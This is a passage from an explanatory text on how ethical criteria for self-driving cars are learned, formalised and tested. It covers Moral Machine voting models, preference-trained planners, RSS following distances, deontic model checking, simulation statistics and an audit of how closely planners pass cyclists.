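Such cases seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a full vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This agreement doesn't show that either method matches what the voters think. Each person had made only about 14 choices, and in tests with artificial voters, even 30 choices per voter were enough to identify the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time.

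The features are a more serious limitation. They include counts of 20 types of character, such as women, elderly men and male athletes, and German and EU law would forbid a planner to use most of these in weighing lives. Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that the choice of features is contentious and that the data contain nothing about probabilities or degrees of harm. They intend the system only for dilemmas that remain when every technical and legal solution has failed, so it does not apply to ordinary situations such as driving behind a cyclist.

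The method could work with better questions and better-informed voters. Some of the same researchers applied it to a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared possible deliveries. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. A regulator could similarly ask cyclists, passengers and drivers to compare overtakes.

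It would then have to decide how much weight to give each group's views. If 5 per cent of voters cycle, averaging all voters' views gives cyclists 5 per cent of the influence over how much danger they face. The title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers to this problem. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes an alternative that learns a separate model for each country from the Moral Machine data and uses a voting rule to combine the models' choices over 100 successive decisions.

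Over such a series, a minority that loses one decision can win another. This is sensible for dividing a committee's budget but poorly suited to road safety. If a tenth of voters wanted cars to wait, the car might wait behind one cyclist in ten, and the other nine would gain nothing.

### A planner trained on two people's preferences

Engineers can use people's choices to train the planner instead of calculating a rule from them. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) with the method that AI companies use to make chatbots more helpful. Their software takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

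The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each direction. The software makes a single decision in each one and doesn't drive a simulated car.

A codebook gave the correct answer for each scenario under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was to hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course. This is a crude reading of Kant, and the researchers used it only to check that the training worked.

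Separately, human raters saw pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. From these choices, the software learned a *reward model*, which gives each action in each situation a score R. The model assumes that:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the rater is expected to prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The planner was then trained over two million steps to increase its reward. The reward model accounted for 70 per cent of the weight in that reward, and fixed safety rules accounted for the rest.

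The trained planner gave the utilitarian answer in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). A planner that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the planner directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters' moral views. They report that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering harm towards somebody else, even when steering would have reduced casualties. The planner accordingly chose self-sacrifice over the utilitarian answer in about half of the scenarios. They conclude that the planner learned the ethics people practise, not ethics as defined by philosophers.

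Mbrice and colleagues chose two raters from a college population because neither had studied the moral theories in question. Two people can't show what humans in general reward, and one unusual rater would make up half the sample. The researchers acknowledge this and make no claim about other people, although the abstract is worded much more strongly. In the Moral Machine, which had millions of participants, saving more lives was one of the strongest preferences.

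The planner probably did not learn even these two people's views. After training with human feedback, it never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although swerving left was correct in 100 of them. A reluctance to steer into people does not easily explain this, because it should apply equally to swerving right, which the planner did often. Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation. The utilitarian answer counted only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare them should usually have scored as correct. The researchers describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the preferences, and that kind of training failure seems at least as likely as the planner having learned a moral principle.

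The word "self-sacrifice" is misleading because the raters weren't in the car and would have been sacrificing its passenger. People approve of that more readily when the car isn't their own.

Despite these problems, the experiment raises a good question about what counts as success. If a regulator wants cars to minimise casualties, engineers should write that rule into the reward, since asking people only adds noise. If the regulator wants cars to follow the public's judgment, the test should measure how well the planner predicts the choices of people who took no part in its training, and shouldn't count disagreement with the utilitarian answer as an error.

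### Language models as judges and drivers

Human raters are slow and expensive, so engineers may be tempted to ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to judge in their place. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested how closely the two agree. He gave 75 versions of such models up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each and calculated how much the same nine factors affected their choices. The distance between a model's nine numbers and the nine human numbers measures how far its preferences are from people's.

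Larger models came closer to the human averages. With size measured in *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, the relationship was roughly:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 per cent closer to people's judgments, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially among smaller models. Nearly all of the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and Takemoto relied on estimates for models whose makers don't publish their size.

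A model that is closer to people in this sense isn't necessarily a better judge. The human averages include a preference for sparing people of higher status, which visitors to the Moral Machine rejected when they could state their views directly. A model that ignored status would score as less like people, even though it did what those visitors said they wanted. The averages also blend the three cultural clusters, so a model could match them perfectly without matching any single country.

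In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the driving and guided it with Confucian texts. A language model extracted keywords from 131 classics, and the researchers reduced the keywords to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, courage and moderation. The language model then drafted 135 traffic situations, each with the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, corrected the drafts.

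At each step, the software finds the three stored cases most like the present one, based on where the surrounding vehicles are now and where they will be in one second. It then gives these cases to the language model, which outputs a decision to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on.

The researchers tested the system on a simulated motorway. A run counted as a success if the car made 30 decisions without a collision:

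| Version | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Confucian cases | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Same cases without the philosophy | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| General safety rules instead | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Told to drive conservatively | 93% | 76% | 55% |

The best competing system from earlier research scored 85, 63.5 and 47 per cent. The Confucian version drove more slowly than the competing systems but much faster than the version with conservative instructions.

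The comparison suggests that the philosophical content did more than make the car drive cautiously. The evidence is weaker in dense traffic, where the Confucian cases beat the same cases without philosophy by 5 percentage points and results varied by about 6 points between rounds of tests. Even with the Confucian cases, more than a quarter of the runs in dense traffic failed, so the system is very far from being ready to carry passengers. The tests measured collisions and speed, which show little about whether the car treated people fairly.

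The library of cases is the more useful idea for a regulator. Anyone can read a stored case and object to it, and engineers can change it without retraining the model. A case about overtaking a cyclist could include a plain-language instruction to wait and the reason for it. Courage might favour passing and moderation might favour waiting, so the principles alone wouldn't determine what the car should do, and whoever writes the case decides. The model also might not follow a case when the situation differs slightly, and the reasoning it writes down might not be what determined its choice.

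### Planners that imitate human driving

In *imitation learning*, a neural network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. It can learn a lot this way, such as how drivers edge into a junction or make room for a van. But it has no way to separate good habits from bad ones, so it also copies close passes and biased yielding at crossings.

The network can even make a habit worse. Suppose the training set contains 100 recordings of a driver behind a cyclist with an oncoming car, as in the running example. The driver waits in 20, makes the close pass in 50 and makes the wide pass in 30. A planner that always picks the most common action will make the close pass every time, so the whole fleet will do what only half the drivers did. A planner that averages the passes will leave about 1.1 metres, a gap that none of the drivers chose.

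Recordings also leave out the driver's reasons. A driver who stays behind a cyclist may be considerate, or may be about to turn off. A network trained only on the recorded behaviour may learn to wait behind cyclists before side roads and squeeze past them everywhere else.

The simplest way to put an ethical constraint into such a planner is to choose which recordings it learns from, but this can have unexpected results. If engineers delete the 50 close passes, the wide pass becomes the most common action, and the car starts crossing the solid line towards oncoming traffic. If they delete the wide passes as well, only 20 recordings remain, which may be too few for the network to learn how to follow a cyclist smoothly. Each deletion is a decision about priorities, like the order of rules in a rulebook, but nobody would see that from a list of deleted files.

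After the network has learned from people, engineers can also train it in simulation and penalise it whenever the gap falls below 1.5 metres. They then have to balance this penalty against the rewards for progress and comfort, which brings back the problem of weights. Changing the required gap means retraining the network, which may unintentionally alter other behaviour.

A third possibility is to make the gap an input. During training, the network receives each recording together with the gap that the driver left, so it learns how a pass at 0.8 metres differs from one at 1.6 metres. An operator could later set the gap to 1.6 metres, and a regulator could check the setting. This works only within the range of the recordings. If hardly any of the recorded drivers left 2 metres, the network has few examples from which to learn a pass at that distance.

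The firmest constraint is a program separate from the network that rejects any path passing too close to the cyclist. Engineers can read and change this program without changing the network, and it applies however the network arrived at its path. It still depends on the sensors, and if every path the network proposes is too close, it needs a safe alternative of its own, such as slowing down and staying behind the cyclist.

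## Testing a driving system against the criteria

Engineers can build a criterion into a planner's rules, its weights or a separate program that rejects bad paths. In every case, a regulator needs evidence that the finished car meets it. Four kinds of check can supply some of that evidence:

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on a model | That the rule holds in every case the model allows | Whether the real car behaves like the model |
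| Simulation | How often the car breaks the criterion in the chosen scenarios | How often it does so in other scenarios |
| Monitoring while driving | That the present plan falls short, in time to change it | Whether the monitor measures the right things |
| Human examiners | Whether the driving looks careful to an experienced person | Faults too rare to come up during a test |

### Proving what a planner ought to do

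An engineer can build a simplified model of a planner and have software check every possible course of events in that model. Temporal logic, which researchers use to check traffic rules, is less suited to obligations. In temporal logic, if something always holds, then it holds now. The same step for obligations would be "if the car ought to stay in its lane, then it stays in its lane", which is false because cars don't always do what they ought to.

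*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) lists four statements that a suitable logic has to distinguish. A car *will* change lanes if that is what happens, even because of a skid. It *can* change lanes if it is able to. It *sees to it* that it changes lanes if its own choice guarantees the change. And it may be true that the car *ought* to change lanes even if it never does.

Separating these statements makes it possible to work out what a car should do after it has broken an obligation. Their earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), gives the example of a car behind a slower one. It ought to stay in its lane, because passing risks a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, it ought to get back. In ordinary temporal logic, "the car always stays in its lane" and "the car is out of its lane" contradict each other, so any conclusion follows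 from the two together.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. It represents the future as a tree whose branches are the possible courses of events, each with a value. Choosing an action rules out some of the branches. An action is *optimal* if no other action is better whatever the other road users do. Obligations then follow from the values:

> The car ought to see to it that A if, and only if, every optimal action guarantees A.

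Their model checker applies this definition in two steps. It first calculates the best and worst value that can follow each action, and drops any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst. It then checks whether A holds on every branch that starts with one of the remaining actions.

Suppose the values in the cyclist example are as follows, with higher numbers being better:

| Option | Worst value | Best value | Always leaves 1.5 m when passing? |
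|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 6 | 8 | Yes, since it doesn't pass |
| CLOSE PASS | 0 | 5 | No |
| WIDE PASS | 1 | 7 | Yes |

The checker drops the close pass because its best value, 5, is below the worst value of waiting. Both remaining options leave at least 1.5 metres, so the car is obliged to leave that much room. It is not obliged to stay behind the solid line, because the wide pass is still among the optimal actions. If an engineer gives saved time more value and the best value of the close pass rises to 6.5, the checker keeps all three options. The obligation to leave room then disappears, even though nobody has changed a rule about cyclists.

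Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the same effect in a published controller for motorway driving. They checked whether the car had an obligation to avoid a collision in the next step. In their first model, it lacked this obligation in almost every state, because another driver could always run into it whatever the car did. They then changed the model so that a collision happened only if the car refused to yield near a motorway entry and the other driver also drove aggressively. With a high enough weight on yielding, yielding was the only optimal action and the obligation held. With different weights, refusing to yield was also optimal, so the obligation failed and the car was permitted to drive aggressively.

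A reviewer could use this method to find out what obligations a set of weights gives a planner, which is hard to tell from the weights alone. But a car that has an obligation may still fail to meet it, for instance by choosing a worse action or misjudging the gap. The method also needs a model with a manageable number of states. Engineers can write one for the part of an explicit planner that decides whether to pass, but a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has no explicit list of states.

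### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to make safe driving provable is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by other vehicles can't stop one of them from hitting it. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

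It has five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way, and don't take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the car must keep far enough back to stop safely even if the road user in front brakes hard. The minimum distance is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)

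v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the road user in front. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the road user in front brakes at b₂ at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose the car follows the cyclist at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds. In metres per second squared, the car's acceleration is 2, its braking is 4 and the cyclist's braking is 6. The first three terms add up to 2.5 + 0.25 + 4.5 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 2.1 metres, gives a minimum gap of about 5.2 metres. A car three metres behind the cyclist breaks the rule, although it may break no traffic law.

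When the distance becomes too short, the car must brake at b₁ or harder once its response time is over, until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way will never hit a vehicle in front that moves forwards and brakes no harder than b₂. If there is a crash, whoever failed to respond properly is to blame. When two cars are heading towards each other, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. In the wide pass, the self-driving car would be the one on the wrong side.

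The minimum distance depends on the assumed values. A cyclist who falls can stop much faster than one who brakes. If the cyclist could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the minimum distance would rise to 7.25 metres. But a car that treated everyone in front as able to stop instantly would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

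RSS also lets a car merge into a gap that makes other traffic slow down, because a car that waited for a gap large enough to disturb no one would block the road. This is sensible in heavy traffic, but it means the rules rely partly on other people's caution. The distance formula doesn't account for who benefits from a manoeuvre.

RSS is quick to compute because the car considers each other road user separately and then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that this ignores accidents between two other road users. For example, a self-driving car that keeps a safe distance from everyone but brakes repeatedly might lead the driver behind it to brake too, and a third driver to run into that second car.

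On their reading, RSS doesn't require a car to refrain from facilitating such an accident. Their formal argument uses Horty's logic, in which refraining from refraining from something means doing it. They conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident it could have avoided facilitating.

The braking example is convincing, but the formal argument is narrower than it looks. "Seeing to it" that an accident happens means guaranteeing it, whereas repeated braking only makes one more likely. The fifth RSS rule, which requires a car to avoid accidents when it can, might also cover the case. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out that rule and the fourth because both were too vague to formalise. But if the fifth rule protects third parties, its vagueness is a serious problem for a system valued mainly for its proofs.

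Translating the rules into logic exposed another problem. The third rule seems to require each car to ensure that it doesn't take the right of way. But if a car is sliding through a junction on a wet road and can't stop, this version requires it to make everyone else give way, which it can't do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced it with an obligation not to proceed without right of way and a shared obligation on all the drivers to let somebody go.

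Later researchers have mostly extended RSS rather than replacing it. The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites work on swerving safely and allowing for sensor uncertainty, a software library, and a study that used recordings of human driving to calibrate the rule for following distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel. Its method turns the proven model into code, so the proof also applies to the code, and engineers can compare the model with a simulation. This connects the model more closely to a working car, but a proof about following distances doesn't answer the objection about accidents between other people.

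### Simulated runs and their statistics

A simulation can test the planner's actual software, including a neural network. The reviewer takes the everyday cases from the test set and randomly varies details such as the cyclist's speed, the width of the road and the distance to the oncoming car. The ranges should come from recordings of real traffic.

To compare two settings of a planner, the reviewer should run both on the same encounters and report the risk to each group separately. The figures below are invented averages, in millionths per encounter:

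| | Passengers | Cyclists | Other drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old setting | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| New setting | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The total risk has hardly changed, but the new setting protects cyclists much better and exposes other drivers to about five times as much risk as before, perhaps because the car now swings over the centre line. The reviewer should calculate these risks with a separate model, because a planner that underestimates the danger to cyclists will also underestimate it in its own report.

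The simulated road users also need to react to the car. Otherwise the simulation can't show, for example, whether the car frightens a cyclist into riding on the kerb.

Suppose the car completes 3,000 independent runs without breaking the criterion. If its true rate of violations were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, that chance is just under 5 per cent, so the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For other numbers of runs without a violation, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

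Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a fleet that meets a million cyclists could break the criterion up to 1,000 times. The figure also applies only to the mix of scenarios that the reviewer sampled. If all 3,000 took place in dry weather, the rate in rain is still unknown.

The runs must also be independent. If an engineer makes 3,000 runs by slightly altering 30 recordings, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, which would put the upper limit on the violation rate at nearly 10 per cent. Repeated attempts also make the test less reliable. A planner with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so if a company submits 14 equally flawed versions, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. Regulators therefore need to know about the failed attempts.

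Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider statistical testing inadequate for proving that a car is safe. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. By their estimate, showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and testing would have to start again after every change to the planner's code. Close passes are far more common than deaths, so testing a criterion about them takes much less driving.

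A simulator may predict one planner's crashes accurately but fail for the next if the new planner does something odd that human drivers find confusing and simulated drivers ignore. The same problem can affect simulated passing distances, so the reviewer should compare some simulated passes with passes on a test track every time the planner changes substantially.

### Checks while the car is driving

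A car can also check its own plans on the road. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) built a monitor based on *meaningful human control*, the idea that an automated system must respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The monitor tests whether the car is doing this for the people it affects.

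Their example is a car behind a cyclist, with three people whose reasons count. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants to ride safely and comfortably, and the driver wants to arrive soon. Each has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete satisfaction. A score stays at 1 until the car crosses a threshold, then falls exponentially:

| Person | When the score starts to fall |
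|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car crosses the centre line |
| Cyclist | The car is within 8 metres; more so after 5 seconds in total |
| Driver | The car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

If any score drops below 0.7, the monitor signals the planner to search for another path. The planner can then relax the traffic rule that kept the car in its lane.

In the simulation, the ordinary controller stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The policymaker's score remained at 1, the driver's fell to zero, and the cyclist's also declined because the car followed closely. With the monitor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the opposite lane, overtook the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds, after which all three scores returned to 1.

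The monitor shows why the car changed its plan, so an investigator could see that it overtook because of the driver's impatience, not the cyclist's discomfort. However, the monitor treats a wait of less than 12 seconds as grounds for breaking a traffic rule, and it has no score for an oncoming driver. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that it detects a conflict without resolving it, and that its thresholds don't capture how people judge whether it is safe to pass.

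A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), uses similar scores to compare four paths on a road with no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights for the three people, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest. The large gap scored highest when the cyclist's weight was high enough, and staying behind scored highest when the policymaker's weight was high enough.

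It would be a mistake to conclude that the smallest gap treats people best. The method averages each score over the whole trajectory, so one dangerous second in a 20-second trajectory counts for only a twentieth of the result. The cyclist's score also barely distinguishes a close pass from a wide one. With the 8-metre threshold, the formula for safety gives:

cyclist's safety score = e^(−0.2 × (8 − distance))

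The score is 0.24 at a distance of 0.8 metres and 0.28 at 1.6 metres. A regulator who relied on these scores would see almost no difference between the two passes in the running example.

Suryana and colleagues also try to prevent engineers from ignoring anyone by multiplying the total by a *balance* factor, which is highest when everyone's weight is equal and zero when anyone's weight is zero. But for any given set of weights, the factor is the same for all four paths, so it can't change which path the car chooses. If an engineer gave the cyclist a weight of 1 per cent, the car would choose the same path with or without the factor.

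The method is more useful in reverse, for working out which priorities would explain what a car did. Suryana and colleagues suggest that approval authorities could use it this way without access to the source code. In the cyclist example, the close pass adds 7.5 millionths of risk in total and saves 60 seconds. A planner that weighs total risk against delay will make that pass only if it treats a second of delay as equivalent to at least 0.125 millionths of risk. At the official American value for preventing a death, this values the passenger's time at more than $4,200 an hour. A reviewer can do the same calculation for a learned planner by watching which passes it makes.

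### Driving tests with human examiners

People can already judge careful driving without a formula, by sitting beside the driver. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, point out that a human driving test covers only a few situations. Society presumes that someone who passes has enough common sense to behave acceptably in the rest. The researchers argue that society probably shouldn't presume the same of self-driving cars, so their test has to examine common sense directly.

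Inside Autonomous Vehicles says that a car's behaviour should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means that the car treats similar situations alike. These criteria cover behaviour that risk figures miss, such as edging towards a cyclist and then hesitating. But a close pass of a cyclist might do well on most of them. It is smooth for the passenger, the car does it the same way every time, and it can be explained as saving the passenger a minute. The result depends on whether an examiner finds the pass reasonable and whether "comfortable" includes the cyclist.

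In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behavioural competencies for testing self-driving cars. The Department for Transport intends them first for applications to run commercial pilots and expects them to help later with full authorisation.

An examiner's standard depends more on training than on definitions. Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, examiners record faults under headings for each competency. The Chief Driving Examiner sets the standard, and supervision keeps the marking consistent. This suggests that "careful" driving can be measured without a precise definition. If 20 trained examiners watched the same close pass and 18 marked it as a fault, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the word is too vague to apply.

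Under the Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials rely mainly on documents. They review the safety case to decide whether the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, and may ask for a demonstration. Once a pilot is running, the operator must report serious occurrences within 24 hours and others within 30 days or at regular intervals. Reportable events will include collisions and traffic infractions. A legal close pass is neither, so officials would probably learn of one only if they saw it during a demonstration.

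The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has a similar problem with lane-keeping systems, which must drive like a competent and careful human. Esra van Dam, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, asks in *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024) what that means and how to measure it. RDW is considering defining such a driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners at the CBR, the body that runs Dutch driving tests. Assessors would compare the system's driving with that standard in several categories.

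This standard is demanding, and higher than the one in an earlier Dutch plan for a "driving licence" for vehicles. In the plan's first stage, according to Compact, the software competes with an average human driver in a virtual environment. Pitane Blue reports that tests on a closed track and then on public roads would follow, starting with a simple vehicle on a fixed route of a few kilometres. *Towards Autonomous Driving* (Vroegop, 2024) reports that RDW also wants behaviour that other people can recognise, understand and predict.

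Examiners are well placed to notice intimidation, such as a car following three metres behind a cyclist, but they see very little driving. If a planner makes a close pass in one of every 20 overtakes, an examiner who watches ten overtakes has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no close passes. A human who drives well for an hour has probably learned habits that carry over to other roads, whereas software may drive perfectly on the test route and later fail because of an unusual bicycle.

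Some examiners should also judge the pass from the cyclist's position, by riding the bicycle on a closed track or at least watching a recording.

### An audit of the cyclist example

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a planner meets the earlier criterion for passing cyclists. The criterion requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres, limits the added risk to the cyclist to 2 in a million, and forbids the planner to take helmets into account.

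The criterion covers only the pass, so the auditor needs a few more requirements. While following, the car must keep the distance from the RSS formula, which is 5.2 metres at 18 km/h. It may not cross a solid line or add more than one millionth to an oncoming driver's risk. When a safe and legal pass becomes possible, the car must usually take it within 20 seconds, because otherwise a planner could meet the criterion by never passing anyone.

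The auditor then fixes the test cases and pass marks before seeing any results:

| Test cases | Amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The example as it stands, with speeds and road widths varied | 3,000 encounters | The car stays behind every time, at the required distance |
| The same road, but a safe and legal pass opens up | Enough for 3,000 completed passes | No pass breaks a limit, and the car passes within 20 seconds in 95% of encounters |
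| Pairs that differ only in the cyclist's helmet | 500 pairs | Average gap differs by less than 5 cm |
| Passes on a track, with examiners in the car and on the bicycle | 60 passes | Most examiners find no serious fault in any pass |

If a fast truck behind the car makes waiting impossible, the case belongs with the dilemmas, in a separate report. If the car has a program that rejects close passes, the auditor should also ask for a proof that it rejects every path with too small a gap. That proof assumes correct sensor readings, so the simulated runs must include realistic sensor errors. The auditor measures each gap from the simulator's record of where everyone was, since the car's own estimate may be wrong.

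The auditor publishes half of the simulated cases so that manufacturers know what to expect, and keeps an equally large set secret. Suppose three planners produce these results:

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed when it should have waited | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Passed within 20 s when it was safe | 2% | 96% | 95% |
| Passes that broke a limit, published cases | 0 of 60 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
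| Passes that broke a limit, secret cases | 0 of 60 | 41 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

Planner A has a perfect record because it hardly ever overtakes. Its 60 published passes without a violation are very weak evidence about how it passes, since they show only that its violation rate is below about 5 per cent. If the auditor had divided by encounters instead of passes, planner A would have looked as good as planner C. Planner A also leaves a queue of drivers behind the cyclist, some of whom may overtake dangerously.

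Planner B is probably tuned to the test. It broke a limit in 1.4 per cent of the secret test overtakes, a rate that would mean almost 14,000 violations in a million overtakes. Its engineers may have done nothing dishonest, since repeatedly fixing faults found in a known set of cases can also tune a planner to those cases. Once the auditor tells them which secret cases failed, the next attempt needs new secret cases.

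Planner C passes this part of the audit, but the auditor still has to check the risk to each group. A planner can protect cyclists by braking so sharply behind them that it endangers the following driver, and none of the limits above would detect that. A low average violation rate can also hide a problem with one type of cyclist. If only 30 of the 3,000 passes involved a cargo bike, the true violation rate for cargo bikes could be nearly 10 per cent even if the test recorded no violations in those 30.

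The audit applies to one version of the software, so the auditor should repeat the simulated runs with fresh cases after an update that affects prediction or planning. The auditor should also compare the test results with the gaps the car leaves in real traffic. If planner C leaves 1.7 metres on average in the test and 1.3 metres on the road, the simulated cyclists may be too easy to pass, or the car may drive differently outside the test.
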